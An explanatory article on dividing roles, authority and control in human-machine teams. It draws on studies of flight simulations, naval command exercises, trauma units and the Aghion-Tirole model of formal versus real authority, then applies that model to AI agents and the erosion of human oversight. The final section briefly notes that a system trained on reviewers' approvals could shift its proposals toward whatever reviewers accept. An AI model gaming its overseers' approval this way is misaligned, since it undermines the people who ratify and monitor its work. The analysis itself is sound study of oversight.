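# How roles and control are divided in teams of people and machines

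## What roles, authority and control mean in a team

A human-machine team is a group of one or more people and one or more automated systems that depend on each other to reach a common result. A pilot and an autopilot form such a team. Many accounts also include a programmer and an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision). The members usually differ in what they can do, so someone has to settle who does which part of the work, who may make decisions, and who may change the arrangement. Psychologists, economists and engineers have all studied how teams settle these questions, but they often use different terms for the same idea and sometimes disagree on what a shared term means.

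A small team in a flight simulation shows what teams have to decide about roles and authority. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a review of 53 experimental papers, describes the team, which flies reconnaissance missions and photographs targets. An AI system acts as navigator, drawing up the flight plan and passing on the waypoints. One person flies the aircraft and another works the camera. Nobody is in overall charge. Each member leads one part of the job, all three communicate freely, and the team disbands when the mission ends.

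Suppose the navigator, an AI system, plans a route that leaves out a target, and the pilot flies it. The photographer may be the only one to notice that a picture is missing, but does not control the aircraft. The pilot could have turned back if anyone had explained why. Who decides, who acts and who could prevent a bad result are separate questions here, and asking "who was in control?" does not answer any of them.

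### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with technical systems, use four terms to take such a case apart.

Control means influencing a situation so that it develops or stays the way the controlling team member prefers. It normally runs as a loop in which the member perceives the situation, selects an action, acts, and then perceives the result. A driver who looks away from the road still steers, but no longer sees the effect. Engineers call this open-loop control, and it works only as long as nothing unexpected happens.

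Ability is having the skill and the means to perceive, select and act. The means include time, tools and staff. A licensed, highly skilled pilot who has two seconds for a manoeuvre that takes four lacks the ability to perform it.

Authority is what a member may and may not do. A designer or employer usually sets it before the work starts. They may also grant change authority, which is the right to alter how control is divided among the members.

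Responsibility applies both before and after a team member acts. Beforehand, someone assigns the member a duty to motivate certain conduct. Afterwards, others judge the member against that duty and hold them to account. What people feel responsible for can differ from what others will blame them for.

A role is the set of tasks and decisions that a team expects one member to handle. A member may have a role but lack the ability, authority or time to carry it out.

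A team member's ability and authority often don't match. A co-pilot who could land the aircraft, but whose captain has kept the controls, has ability without authority. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the driver could have authority without ability. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the automation took over the car. The driver kept the right to override it but could no longer do anything useful with that right. The designers accepted the mismatch because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the machine.

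A team member can also have responsibility alone. An operator may be held responsible for a crash even though the automation did the entire task and the operator, who was watching, had no real chance to step in. Control can also exist without authority. When a horse shies at something its driver has not yet seen, it determines where the cart goes for a second or two, although nobody gave it the right to and nobody will hold it responsible. The definitions exclude only control without ability, since a member who cannot perceive, choose or act can get the preferred result only by luck.

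Good design keeps the quantities in a certain order. For any member, let *r* be the share of the control task for which the member is responsible, *a* the share that the member may carry out, and *b* the share that the member is able to carry out. The rule is then

*r* ≤ *a* ≤ *b*.

If an automated car needs its driver for at least a fifth of the driving, *b* is 0.8 for the automation. A manufacturer that permits the car to drive alone sets *a* at 1 and breaks the rule. An insurer also breaks it by holding the driver accountable for everything (*r* = 1) when the system leaves the driver only a fifth of the driving. In the photography team, a commander who blamed the photographer for the missing picture would make the same mistake as the insurer.

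The inequality is a norm for designers, and the shares in it serve more to illustrate the division than to measure it. Courts do divide liability into percentages after an accident, but beforehand responsibility is usually divided in words, and rather vaguely. The people behind the machine are responsible for its correct behaviour within the state of the art, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual prescribes.

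### Three ways in which teams differ

These distinctions cause more trouble in some teams than in others. Researchers have many schemes for sorting teams into types, as Jessica Wildman and colleagues note in an abstract carried by Social Science Space, *Task Types and Team-Level Attributes* (2011). Their paper tries to merge the existing schemes. In *Beyond team types and taxonomies*, Hollenbeck, Beersma and Schouten (2012) observed that researchers agreed more about the dimensions underlying the types than about the types themselves, and proposed instead to describe any team by its position on three scales.

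Skill differentiation is the degree to which members have specialised abilities that others in the team cannot replace. Authority differentiation is the degree to which the right to decide is concentrated in some members. Temporal stability is the degree to which members have worked together before and expect to continue. The photography team scores high on skill differentiation and low on the other two scales. If it had a commander who could veto any waypoint, its authority differentiation would rise, but its skill differentiation and temporal stability would stay the same. A quiz team in which three or four people and an AI system each guess an answer and then agree on one scores low on both skill and authority differentiation.

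Scales can describe a team as somewhat specialised, or as becoming more so, without changing its type. Categories make it easier to count and compare studies, which is why Hughes and Habli preferred those of Wildman and colleagues for their review. Both approaches are difficult to apply to machines. Hughes and Habli found it hard to determine a team's lifespan from an experiment with an AI system, so they asked instead whether the task, outside the laboratory, would be a single event or part of a standing arrangement. It is also unclear what a shared past means for a program that may keep no record of it.

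### How members depend on each other

Interdependence is how team members must, or usefully can, rely on each other in joint work. Pooled interdependence is the loosest kind. Wagner and Hollenbeck, writing on role relationships in organisations, apply the term to people who share a resource, such as money, equipment or expertise, but little else. An example is two surveyors who use the same drone on alternate days. Hughes and Habli adopt a definition based on output, in which each member adds something to the team's result without interacting with the others, as when five people each label their own batch of images.

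In sequential interdependence, one member must act before another can, which Wagner and Hollenbeck describe as a chain of one-way interactions. For example, an AI system recommends a label for a photograph, and a person then makes the final classification. In reciprocal interdependence, two members depend on each other. In one experiment in the review, a person and an AI system played the video game *Rocket League* as teammates and passed the ball to each other. In intensive interdependence, all the members depend on one another at once. The photography team works this way because the route, the flying and the pictures have to fit together throughout the mission.

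Each pattern gives members a different chance to prevent a bad result. In a pooled team, a careless labeller spoils only one batch, but no colleague checks it. In a chain, the chance depends mostly on position. The person who classifies the photograph last can discard the machine's error, but the machine cannot correct the person's. Members who go back and forth can correct each other if each understands enough of the other's part to recognise a mistake. Intensive work adds observers, but also more ways for one member's error to reach everyone else.

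Experiments have covered these patterns unevenly. In the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli coded, two of which came from one paper, 22 teams worked sequentially, 18 intensively, 14 reciprocally and none in the pooled pattern. This gap is noticeable because an office whose employees each consult an AI assistant and never discuss the results comes close to the pooled pattern.

### Roles that members can and cannot swap

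Roles in a team are *divisional* when the members have split the work but each could do any part of it. They are *functional* when the members could not change places. The distinction depends on what members can do rather than what they are currently doing. Two teammates in *Rocket League* have divisional roles, since either can defend or score. A software engineer in a group of researchers has a functional role if nobody else there can program.

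Of the 54 studies of mixed teams, 42 used functional roles and 12 used divisional roles. In some of the studies with functional roles, a member lacks the skill for another's job, while in others the member lacks access or permission. One experiment used the cooking game *Overcooked* and let each player reach only certain steps, such as chopping or frying, so the two had to cooperate even if either could have cooked well alone. In the many studies where an AI system advises and a person decides, Hughes and Habli count the roles as functional partly because only the person may make the final choice, though the person could often have done the whole task alone.

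A manager who wants to change how a team divides its work can quickly give members permission to do each other's jobs. If members lack the skill, they need training or the team needs a new member, and until then the permission is of little use. Skill differentiation, as Hollenbeck, Beersma and Schouten use the term, concerns only differences in skill, so a count of functional roles overstates how specialised these teams were.

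### Teammate or tool

All of this assumes that a machine can be a member of a team, but researchers disagree about when it is one. One workable way to decide is to look at the machine's role. A machine is a member when the team expects it to handle certain tasks and decisions without step-by-step instruction, and the other members arrange their work around that expectation. It is a tool when a person chooses each use of it and decides what to do with each result. By this test, the AI navigator is a member, a pocket calculator is a tool, and a program that suggests a label for every image in a queue is somewhere in between.

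Some engineers instead judge a software agent by its conduct. They consider it a team player if others can observe its status and intentions, predict what it will do and direct it, and if it can direct others in turn. Psychologists who study all-human groups often reserve the word "team" for groups with clear boundaries, established interdependence and fairly stable membership. A person and a program that play a single round of a video game together would not qualify. Still others count a machine as a teammate if the people working with it regard it as one.

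The fullest definition that Hughes and Habli quote comes from a 2023 review by Berretta and colleagues. It describes human-AI teaming as a process in which at least one person and at least one partly autonomous AI system work as a team and rely on each other to reach a shared aim. Each side is supposed to bring "unique and complementary capabilities". The members coordinate, communicate, and adapt their roles as the work proceeds. They need to share their intentions, their awareness of the situation, their mental models (working pictures of the task and of each other), and trust.

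Hughes and Habli object that this definition can't be used to tell a teammate from a tool, because the phrase about acting as team members assumes what the definition is meant to establish. They also ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI system, and whether that goal would be the single task or the purpose of the whole team. They point out that a vehicle, an automatic light or a calculator could count as interdependent with its user if the term is read generously enough. Their screening of the literature supports the objection. Of the 252 papers left after earlier rounds, they discarded 111 that used "human-AI teaming" only to refer to the performance of a system containing people and AI, and gave no further information about the set-up.

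Hughes and Habli then applied the definition strictly. It would exclude 18 studies in which an AI system merely assists one person, who stays in charge throughout, and another seven in which people and machines do the same job, so that neither side's capabilities are unique. That is 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%. The figure looks low, because Hughes and Habli count only within their main clusters of similar teams. Their tables list five more studies with interchangeable roles outside those clusters, so applying the same rule to all 54 studies would exclude 30. One of the two authors did all the coding, and another reader might classify a few studies differently, but hardly enough to make the definition fit the studies.

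Hughes and Habli keep "human-AI team" as an umbrella term and do not draw a dividing line of their own. They ask researchers to report exactly how the members of each team depend on each other and who leads, and they doubt that categories made for all-human teams will ever be sufficient. Where the line falls matters in practice because a safety analyst has to know where the system under assessment begins and ends, and a regulator has to decide whether to oversee a clinician and an AI medical device separately or as one.

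However, the label is of limited use for studying control. AI systems advised others in 32 of the 54 studies and managed others in only two, so the formal right to decide lay largely with people. But an adviser with no authority can still determine the result if the person who decides cannot tell good advice from bad. Similarly, the pilot in the photography team specialises in flying but relies on a route from a navigator whose planning the pilot may be unable to check, and the mission's success depends on pictures that someone else takes. Specialisation lets the team do what none of the three could do alone, but it also raises the question of how much control each member has over the outcome.

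## How teams of human specialists divide work and authority

Organisations that divide work among specialists must decide early how narrow each role should be. *The Influence of Training and Structure Transitioning On Command and Control* (Ilgen and Hollenbeck, 2002) describes an experiment on this choice with 320 people in 80 teams. The teams defended an airspace in a military simulator, using four kinds of vehicle. Some teams had divisional roles, so each member received one vehicle of every kind. Others had functional roles, which were narrower and made members depend more on each other.

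Neither arrangement was better overall. Divisional teams did well when aircraft could arrive from any direction. When the aircraft all started from a similar place and flew from north-west to south-east, functional teams did better because the divisional teams had important vehicles too far from the action. In divisional teams, each member had to master four different vehicles, and those teams whose members had higher cognitive ability got better results, provided that the arrangement suited the pattern of attack. Cognitive ability made no such difference in functional teams.

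A specialised team seems to depend more on how well its members' work fits together than on how clever each member is. Ilgen and Hollenbeck therefore expected roles to be easier to broaden than to narrow. People in broad roles get used to working on their own and may keep the habit after a reorganisation that requires them to talk to each other.

### The leader who decides on specialists' advice

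Many teams combine their specialists' work by giving one person the final decision. *Hierarchical team decision making* (Humphrey, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2002) reviews research on such teams, in which a formal leader decides on the basis of advice from subordinates or other informed people. The leader usually can't do the specialists' work. The National Academies' guide for people in charge, *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), warns that leaders must rely on staff for technical detail in fields where they will never be experts, and that getting full and unbiased advice takes deliberate effort.

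Ilgen, Major and colleagues, in *Decision Making in Teams* (1991), modelled such a team by extending an older model of how one person makes a judgement. In the older model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1940s and 1950s, a person looks at a limited set of cues and gives each a weight. Someone hiring staff might give a lot of weight to an applicant's years of experience and very little to the covering letter. In the team version, different specialists see different cues. Each specialist makes a recommendation, and the recommendations then serve as cues for the leader. With three specialists, the leader's judgement *d* is

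*d* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃,

where each *r* is a recommendation and each *w* is the weight that the leader gives it.

Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995) used this approach in *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making* to explain why some teams decide more accurately than others. Their theory has three team-level factors. Team informity is how much of the relevant information the members have. Staff validity is how well the members' recommendations predict the correct decision. Hierarchical sensitivity is how well the leader weights those recommendations. The theory is "multilevel" because beneath these factors are smaller quantities, which are how much the members know about a particular case, how good one member's advice is, and how well the leader weights that member's advice.

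A small example shows how the factors differ. Suppose three specialists rate the threat from an approaching aircraft on a scale from 0 to 10, and the correct rating is 7. The specialists recommend 8, 5 and 2. A leader who trusts them equally takes the average and arrives at 5. A leader who has learned that the first specialist is usually the best judge might use weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8.

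Better weighting has removed nearly all the error. Now a second aircraft appears with the same speed, altitude and heading, and the specialists again recommend 8, 5 and 2. This one is flying along a route reserved for airliners, which makes the correct rating 2, but none of the specialists has checked the route, so the leader arrives at 6.8 again. Neither different weights nor a more elaborate formula can rate both aircraft correctly, because the recommendations are identical and any formula will give both the same rating. If the leader wants to limit the larger of the two errors, the best rating for both is 4.5, which is wrong by 2.5 each time. To do better, the leader has to check the route or ask someone about it.

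In July 1988, a mistake of this sort led the crew of the *Vincennes*, a US Navy ship in the Persian Gulf, to shoot down an Iranian airliner on a routine flight. They had taken it for a hostile military aircraft. Ilgen and colleagues cite the case as one reason for the interest in how teams make decisions.

They also designed a computer exercise to study the problem in the laboratory. Four people play the staff of a naval force that has to judge the threat from unidentified aircraft, using nine cues such as speed and altitude. The leader is on an aircraft carrier, and the three subordinates are at a coastal station, on a cruiser and in a reconnaissance aircraft. In one early version, each subordinate could measure five of the cues directly and the leader could measure three. To get any other cue, they had to ask a colleague who had it, and the colleague had to pass it on. Each subordinate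 therefore had some control over what the leader knew. Participants learned beforehand how the cues combine to determine the threat, so the exercise tested mostly how well they shared and used information.

The first tests of the theory, with 492 students on a command-and-control simulator, supported it. *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998) reports a later study of 95 four-person teams, in which the theory's factors accounted for over half of the variance in the accuracy of the teams' decisions. Some of that large share is built in, because a team is almost certain to be fairly accurate if its advisers' recommendations predict the right answer and its leader weights them well. The theory is more useful for finding where a particular team goes wrong than for predicting accuracy.

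The theory also covers only part of what people mean by accuracy. In another experiment, with 420 people in 105 teams, it held across levels of staff specialisation but not across the separate components of accuracy. It is best at explaining how closely a team's decisions rise and fall with the correct ones. A team that rates every aircraft two points too high would do perfectly on that component, even though all its ratings would be wrong.

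Of the three factors, only hierarchical sensitivity depends mainly on the leader, and it is hard to acquire. Ilgen and colleagues describe an experiment by Brehmer and Hagafors (1986) in which participants played leaders and received recommendations that supposedly came from three subordinates. The leaders did not easily learn to make good decisions from these recommendations, and it was unclear whether having a staff made their task any simpler than looking at the cues directly.

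Weighting advice well may also fail to make up for poor information. Hedlund (1993), in *Computer-Mediated versus Face-to-Face Communication in Hierarchical Team Decision Making*, compared teams that met in person with teams that communicated through computers. Leaders of the computer teams weighted advice better, but the in-person teams scored higher on team informity and staff validity and made more accurate decisions. This fits the example of the two aircraft, although the teams also differed in how much they talked and what they talked about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

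The link between the factors and the result is not always so clear. Hedlund (1997), in *The Influence of Sex Composition and Task Sex-Linkage on Decision Making*, studied 87 teams and found that male-dominated teams generally did better than female-dominated ones on three key decision processes, but that the teams' accuracy did not differ significantly. She suggested that the teams had reached similar results by different methods. Researchers also disagree about the factors themselves. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams*, which relies on simulated teams, keeps hierarchical sensitivity but combines it with a single measure of how well the members predict the correct decision.

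The leader in all these teams keeps the right to decide, which economists distinguish from effective control over a decision. The leader loses some of that control when an adviser overlooks something or doesn't pass it on. Human members can partly make up for this through voice, which means raising matters nobody asked about. An officer who notices that an aircraft has airline markings can tell the leader even if nobody listed markings as a cue. A machine that produces only a threat score can't do this. An AI agent that writes in ordinary language can, but only if it has access to the relevant fact, has a way to reach the leader, and reports things it wasn't asked about. A leader who adds such a system to the team should find out what it will report without being asked, as well as how accurate its recommendations are.

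### Handing the lead over and taking it back

Unlike the naval exercise, which had one leader throughout, a hospital trauma unit can change leaders several times while treating one patient. In *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Klein, Ziegert and colleagues studied a large US trauma centre that admits more than 7,000 patients a year. They interviewed 33 members of its resuscitation unit and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat some 175 patients, usually from about ten feet away.

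A team forms when a patient arrives and typically works for 15 to 60 minutes. Its members work shifts of different lengths, and some have never met. When asked who the leader was, most people named three, which at first confused the researchers. The most senior is the attending surgeon, an experienced trauma specialist. The second is the fellow, a doctor who has finished specialist training and is spending an extra year at the centre. The third is the admitting resident, a trainee who may have joined the unit only days before and will leave within a month or two.

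Only one of the team's leaders is expected to direct the treatment at any moment. In one case, an attending surgeon arrived after a car crash victim, glanced at the team and sat down about eight feet from the bed with some paperwork, leaving the fellow in charge. When the patient moaned several times, the surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow and ordered specific tests. He then sat down again, and the fellow took over. In what Klein and colleagues call dynamic delegation, senior leaders rapidly and repeatedly hand over the active leadership role and take it back.

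The more urgent or unfamiliar a patient's condition is, the more likely the attending surgeon or fellow is to lead rather than hand over to a junior doctor. Temperament also matters, since some senior doctors like to do things themselves and others prefer to stand back. They hand over more readily when they trust the junior's skill and are confident that they could repair any mistake. One fellow said the aim was to give trainees "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient", and compared this to teaching a student pilot with a second set of controls within reach.

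The lead can move between doctors, but seniority limits who can take it. The attending surgeon can take it from anyone, the fellow can take it from the resident, and nobody can take it from someone more senior. A resident directing a resuscitation has authority over the treatment, but the senior doctors keep the authority to change who leads.

The researchers argue that this system serves both patients and novices. Trainees learn by leading real cases and making small mistakes, and a senior doctor steps in before those mistakes become serious. The two aims also support each other over time. After a major freeway pile-up, the unit can treat everyone reliably only if its senior doctors have spent the previous weeks training the junior ones.

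The study gives a convincing account of how the system works, but it doesn't measure these benefits. Klein and colleagues looked at a single centre and did not compare the results of different leaders or teams. In the second round of interviews, they asked people whether their draft conclusions were right. About 40 percent called the conclusions entirely accurate and the rest suggested changes. This is a reasonable way to catch errors, but people may go along with a researcher's summary. The account of when leaders delegate has firmer support. Klein and colleagues discuss Leana's (1987) study of an insurance company, which measured delegation by the size of the claims that adjusters could settle alone. Supervisors delegated less when the decision was important, and more when they trusted the adjuster and when the adjuster was objectively competent.

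Even an attending surgeon with full authority does not control everything that happens. A surgeon who is busy with one patient may have to leave another to the fellow for ten minutes. A nurse is often the one who notices when a junior doctor is in trouble. The unit's nurses rank below the residents but often know more than they do. When a resident is making a mistake, the nurses either tell the resident to stop or fetch the attending surgeon. Senior doctors know this, so they are more willing to leave a patient with a resident.

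Klein and colleagues consider three conditions essential. A commitment to training novices gives senior doctors a reason to hand over work they can do better themselves, and a commitment to good and consistent results leads them to take it back when necessary. A hierarchy based on expertise makes the others willing to accept both decisions. Shared routines, skilled nurses and the knowledge that everyone will soon move on also help. A fellow who dislikes a particular surgeon can wait for the rota to change, and a resident knows that seniority will come with time.

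A machine may not fit into this hierarchy. Rank works in the trauma unit because it is a good guide to skill, so the person who takes over can usually do the job better. An AI system may be better than its supervisor at reading a scan but worse at noticing that the patient is in pain, so rank no longer shows who should lead. The supervisor may also be unable to repair the system's mistakes, which removes one of the main reasons to feel safe handing over control. Designers have to decide separately whether the machine may take control on its own initiative.

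Machines also lack the human members' stake in the team's work. Residents accept interruptions partly because they know the senior doctor is trying to protect the patient, and partly because they expect to hold that position themselves one day. A machine has no such career. Giving it a case doesn't train a future surgeon, and may take practice away from someone who needs it. A hospital could still have good reasons to use the machine, but it would need another way to train its junior doctors.

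Dynamic delegation doesn't suit every team. It relies on differences in status and reinforces them. Klein and colleagues doubt that it helps a team learn together or be creative. They point to research in which cardiac surgery teams that had to adopt a new procedure benefited when their leaders played down differences in rank.

### Knowing who knows what

Both arrangements work better if people know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory in the 1980s for a system in which people rely on each other to remember different things and share an understanding of who knows what. People in such a system don't have to learn everything the others know. For example, a software engineer who has forgotten how the billing system works can deal with a fault in it by going straight to the colleague who remembers.

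Liang, Moreland and Argote tested the idea in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995). They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either alone or in groups. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. Those who had trained in groups stayed in them, and those who had trained alone were put into new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. From videotapes of the sessions, the researchers concluded that the advantage came mainly from transactive memory. Members of the better groups tended to remember different parts of the task, and they trusted each other's knowledge.

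In a follow-up, Moreland and colleagues gave people the same kind of group training but moved them to new groups before the test. These people did no better than people who had learned alone. They could still use what they had learned about the radio, but their knowledge of who could do what no longer applied.

Teams in the trauma unit change so often that their members have little of this personal knowledge. Klein and colleagues found that people there rarely spoke about leaders by name and instead described what "the attending" or "the fellow" usually does. They trust a position and the training behind it, which lets strangers work together within minutes. But a position is a weaker guide to what a particular person can do, so senior doctors still have to judge how far to trust each new fellow or resident.

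A leader can assign tasks and move people between teams, but can't order them to know each other's strengths. A team's shared beliefs about who knows what may also be wrong without anyone noticing. If three engineers each believe that one of the others knows how to restore the backups, the team may not find out that none of them does until the system fails.

Shared training is the condition a machine is most likely to lack. Its developers have usually trained it elsewhere, so its new colleagues haven't seen which parts of the work it does poorly. They can learn this by working with it for a while, but the machine may not keep a record of what they are good at. An update can also change what the machine does well. Even though the team's membership hasn't changed, its colleagues then have to learn its strengths and weaknesses again, much as they would with a new member.

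## Why the right to decide does not bring control of the outcome

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Like the naval leader who depends on specialists, people can have formal authority without much real authority. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

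### How a subordinate gains real authority

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts on another's behalf. Suppose the principal is a head of purchasing and the agent is a buyer on her staff. They are choosing among several suppliers that look alike on paper. At least one is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than choosing none.

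The best supplier for the company is worth *B* to the principal. The buyer's favourite is worth *b* to him, perhaps because it is easy to deal with or would look good on his CV. Congruence is the degree to which their interests overlap. If the buyer's favourite wins the contract, the principal gets *αB* on average, and if the principal's favourite wins, the buyer gets *βb* on average. Both *α* and *β* are greater than 0 and at most 1. In a simple special case, both equal the probability that the two people prefer the same supplier.

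Both then investigate. Each learns either what every supplier is worth or nothing at all. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. A higher probability takes more effort, which lowers the principal's payoff by *g*ₚ(*E*) and the agent's by *g*ₐ(*e*).

If the principal knows the suppliers, she picks the one she prefers, whatever the buyer recommends. If only the buyer knows, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because it is worth *αB* to her on average and turning it down is worth nothing. If neither knows, they sign no contract. The expected payoffs are therefore

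*u*ₚ = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*ₚ(*E*) for the principal, and

*u*ₐ = *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*) for the agent.

The agent has real authority when he knows the suppliers and the principal doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The principal could still legally overrule him then, but has no reason to.

The agent's choice of *e* depends on *E*. His effort does not change the first term of his payoff, so he weighs only (1 − *E*)*eb* against the cost of investigating. If *b* is 1 and his cost is *e*²/2, his best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*. (This cost function is a simplification, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the marginal cost becomes infinite as *e* approaches 1.) When *E* is 0.3, the principal knows the suppliers 30% of the time and the agent knows them 70%. She makes the choice in 30% of cases, he in effect makes it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the remaining 21% end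 without a contract. If she becomes busier and *E* falls to 0.1, the shares are 10%, 81% and 9%.

The agent gains partly because the principal overrules him less often and partly because he works harder. If his effort had stayed at 0.7, his share would have risen only to 63%. Investigating benefits him only when she does not know the answer herself, so the more closely she checks, the less he investigates.

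In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right answer until someone looks for it, and a subordinate loses the reason to look when the superior is likely to find it first. They contrast this with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer checking makes people behave better.

Losing control can therefore leave the principal better off. In this example, *B* is 100 and the cost of her own effort is ignored. When *α* is 0.8, checking less raises her expected payoff from 69.2 to 74.8, because the buyer's extra work is worth more to her than the choices she gives up. When *α* is 0.5, checking less lowers her payoff from 54.5 to 50.5. The gain and the loss are equal when *α* is 0.625.

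A principal who wants still more initiative from the agent can also give him the formal right to decide. The agent then works harder because the principal can't overrule him, but he chooses the option he prefers even when she knows a better one. Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the agent, decisions they trust the agent to make, and new kinds of decisions they have no experience with.

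### What causes superiors to lose control

Aghion and Tirole discuss overload more fully than any other cause. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so *E* falls for all of them. Aghion and Tirole argue that an organisation does best with somewhat more subordinates than its head can supervise properly, because this convinces the subordinates that she will not interfere. They would not believe her if she simply promised to work less.

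Urgency has a similar effect. If the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, every day she spends investigating delays the project. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the less time she can spend, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves the proposal without checking it. Outside members of a thesis jury, who get involved only once the thesis is finished, usually have to accept it for the same reason.

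A superior may also accept a subordinate's proposal even when she knows she would prefer another, to protect the subordinate's initiative. If she deals with many subordinates over the years, she can build a reputation for overruling them only when a proposal would cause a real loss. In a single encounter, a promise not to overrule wouldn't be credible, because an informed superior would always choose her own project.

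Adding superiors does not reliably restore control. If several partners share the profit equally, each gains only a fraction of the benefit of checking and may leave it to the others. The partners together learn less than a single owner would when the burden of effort rises quadratically, but they can learn more when it rises very steeply, because each does only a little. If the superiors want different things, one may veto the agent's proposal, or the agent may exploit their disagreement.

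Aghion and Tirole list lenient rules in their abstract as another reason control shifts to subordinates, but they don't model such rules separately. They mention that a superior can bring interests closer together by enforcing rules on what subordinates may do, so looser rules presumably let through more proposals that suit the subordinate but not the superior. Measuring performance well also shifts control to subordinates, because a subordinate who earns a bonus for results finds more good projects and his superior has less reason to check them. In the 1980s, General Electric ran its established businesses mainly through budgets and bonuses, while head office was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment.

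The agent can also influence how much the principal knows. In the model, if he has information that would make her investigation easier, he shares it only if *β* is greater than *e*, that is, if he gains more from her choosing well than he expects to gain from getting his own way. For example, a buyer with *β* at 0.5 who knows the suppliers 70% of the time (*e* = 0.7) would not share it.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the model in a Zurich laboratory. A principal and an agent had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the 35 hidden cards, one paid the principal 40, another paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. Each player's best card paid the other 20 or 35 points, depending on the version of the game. Players bought a chance of seeing all the cards, and the one without authority could recommend a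 card.

Principals who had seen the cards always chose their own favourite, and those who had not seen them followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases. The 94.1% figure supports the model's account of how subordinates gain real authority, although uninformed principals in the game had few sensible alternatives. A manager, by contrast, can ask a buyer for reasons or send him back to look again.

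Other results did not fit the model. When principals would have earned more by giving up the right to decide, they gave it up only about 40% of the time. They were also less willing to delegate after an agent had overruled them. Between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort, even though a little effort cost almost nothing and would have increased their earnings. Taking away people's authority seems to discourage them more than costs and benefits would predict.

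### Splitting a decision into four steps

Organisations rarely leave a whole decision to one person. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the process into four steps:

- Initiation is drawing up proposals.
- Ratification is choosing which proposals to carry out.
- Implementation is carrying them out.
- Monitoring is measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

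They group initiation with implementation as "decision management" and ratification with monitoring as "decision control".

Fama and Jensen argue that when decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, the people who manage decisions should not also control them. A buyer who proposes a supplier, approves the contract, places the orders and assesses the results could favour a friend for years. If someone else approves the contract and reviews the deliveries, that person has two chances to notice the favouritism.

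Separating management from control is not always worthwhile. In a small firm where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them do both. The usual safeguard is that they own the business, so their mistakes cost them their own money. This limits the choice of managers to people who have some wealth and are willing to risk it. In a large organisation, knowledge is scattered and hard to pass on, so proposals have to come from many people who own little or none of the organisation. Fama and Jensen support their case by looking at which kinds of organisation survive, which is weaker evidence than comparing similar firms with and without the separation.

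Aghion and Tirole's model shows a weakness in this safeguard. The person who ratifies has formal authority, but if she knows nothing about suppliers, she will approve what the buyer proposes, and the separation will be only formal. Fama and Jensen partly anticipate this problem, noting that the knowledge needed for control is scattered too, so large organisations also have to delegate ratification and monitoring to people who know enough to do them.

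When an AI agent prepares a purchase and places the order after a person approves it, the agent handles initiation and implementation. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, people should keep ratification and monitoring, because the agent bears none of the financial consequences. In a small firm, the same people can handle all four steps because they risk their own money, but that safeguard isn't available here because the agent has no money to lose.

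### When the subordinate is a machine

If an AI agent takes over the buyer's job of comparing suppliers, its chance of finding the right answer depends on its design, the data it can reach and the computing time its users pay for. The possibility that the principal will overrule it does not reduce its effort. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formal vocabulary of delegation carries over to AI agents, but that economists developed principal-agent theory for parties who pursue their own interests under contracts. Only some of Aghion and Tirole's results require such a party.

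Real authority remains after the change, because (1 − *E*)*e* depends only on who knows what. But checking no longer affects initiative. The table compares the human buyer with a machine whose *e* stays at 0.7, using *B* = 100 and *α* = 0.8 and again ignoring the cost of the principal's effort.

| Principal's chance of knowing | Human agent's real authority | Principal's payoff with human | Machine's real authority | Principal's payoff with machine |
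|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.3 | 49% | 69.2 | 49% | 69.2 |
| *E* = 0.1 | 81% | 74.8 | 63% | 60.4 |

Checking less helped the principal when she worked with a human, but it hurts her when she works with a machine, because nothing makes up for the choices she no longer makes. For the same reason, a reputation for restraint has no value with a machine, and being overloaded no longer benefits her. The result would change if developers trained the system on reviewers' approvals, because its proposals could then shift towards whatever reviewers tend to accept.

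In the model, the human principal keeps investigating until the marginal cost of her effort equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she investigates less as the machine improves. If her cost is *BE*²/2, her best choice is *E* = 1 − *αe*. With *α* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.5, she knows the answer 60% of the time and the machine has real authority in 20% of cases. If an upgrade raises *e* to 0.95, she knows the answer 24% of the time and the machine has real authority in 72% of cases. Her formal authority hasn't changed. She hasn't been careless either, since with *B* at 100 her payoff, net of effort, rises from 58 to 79.

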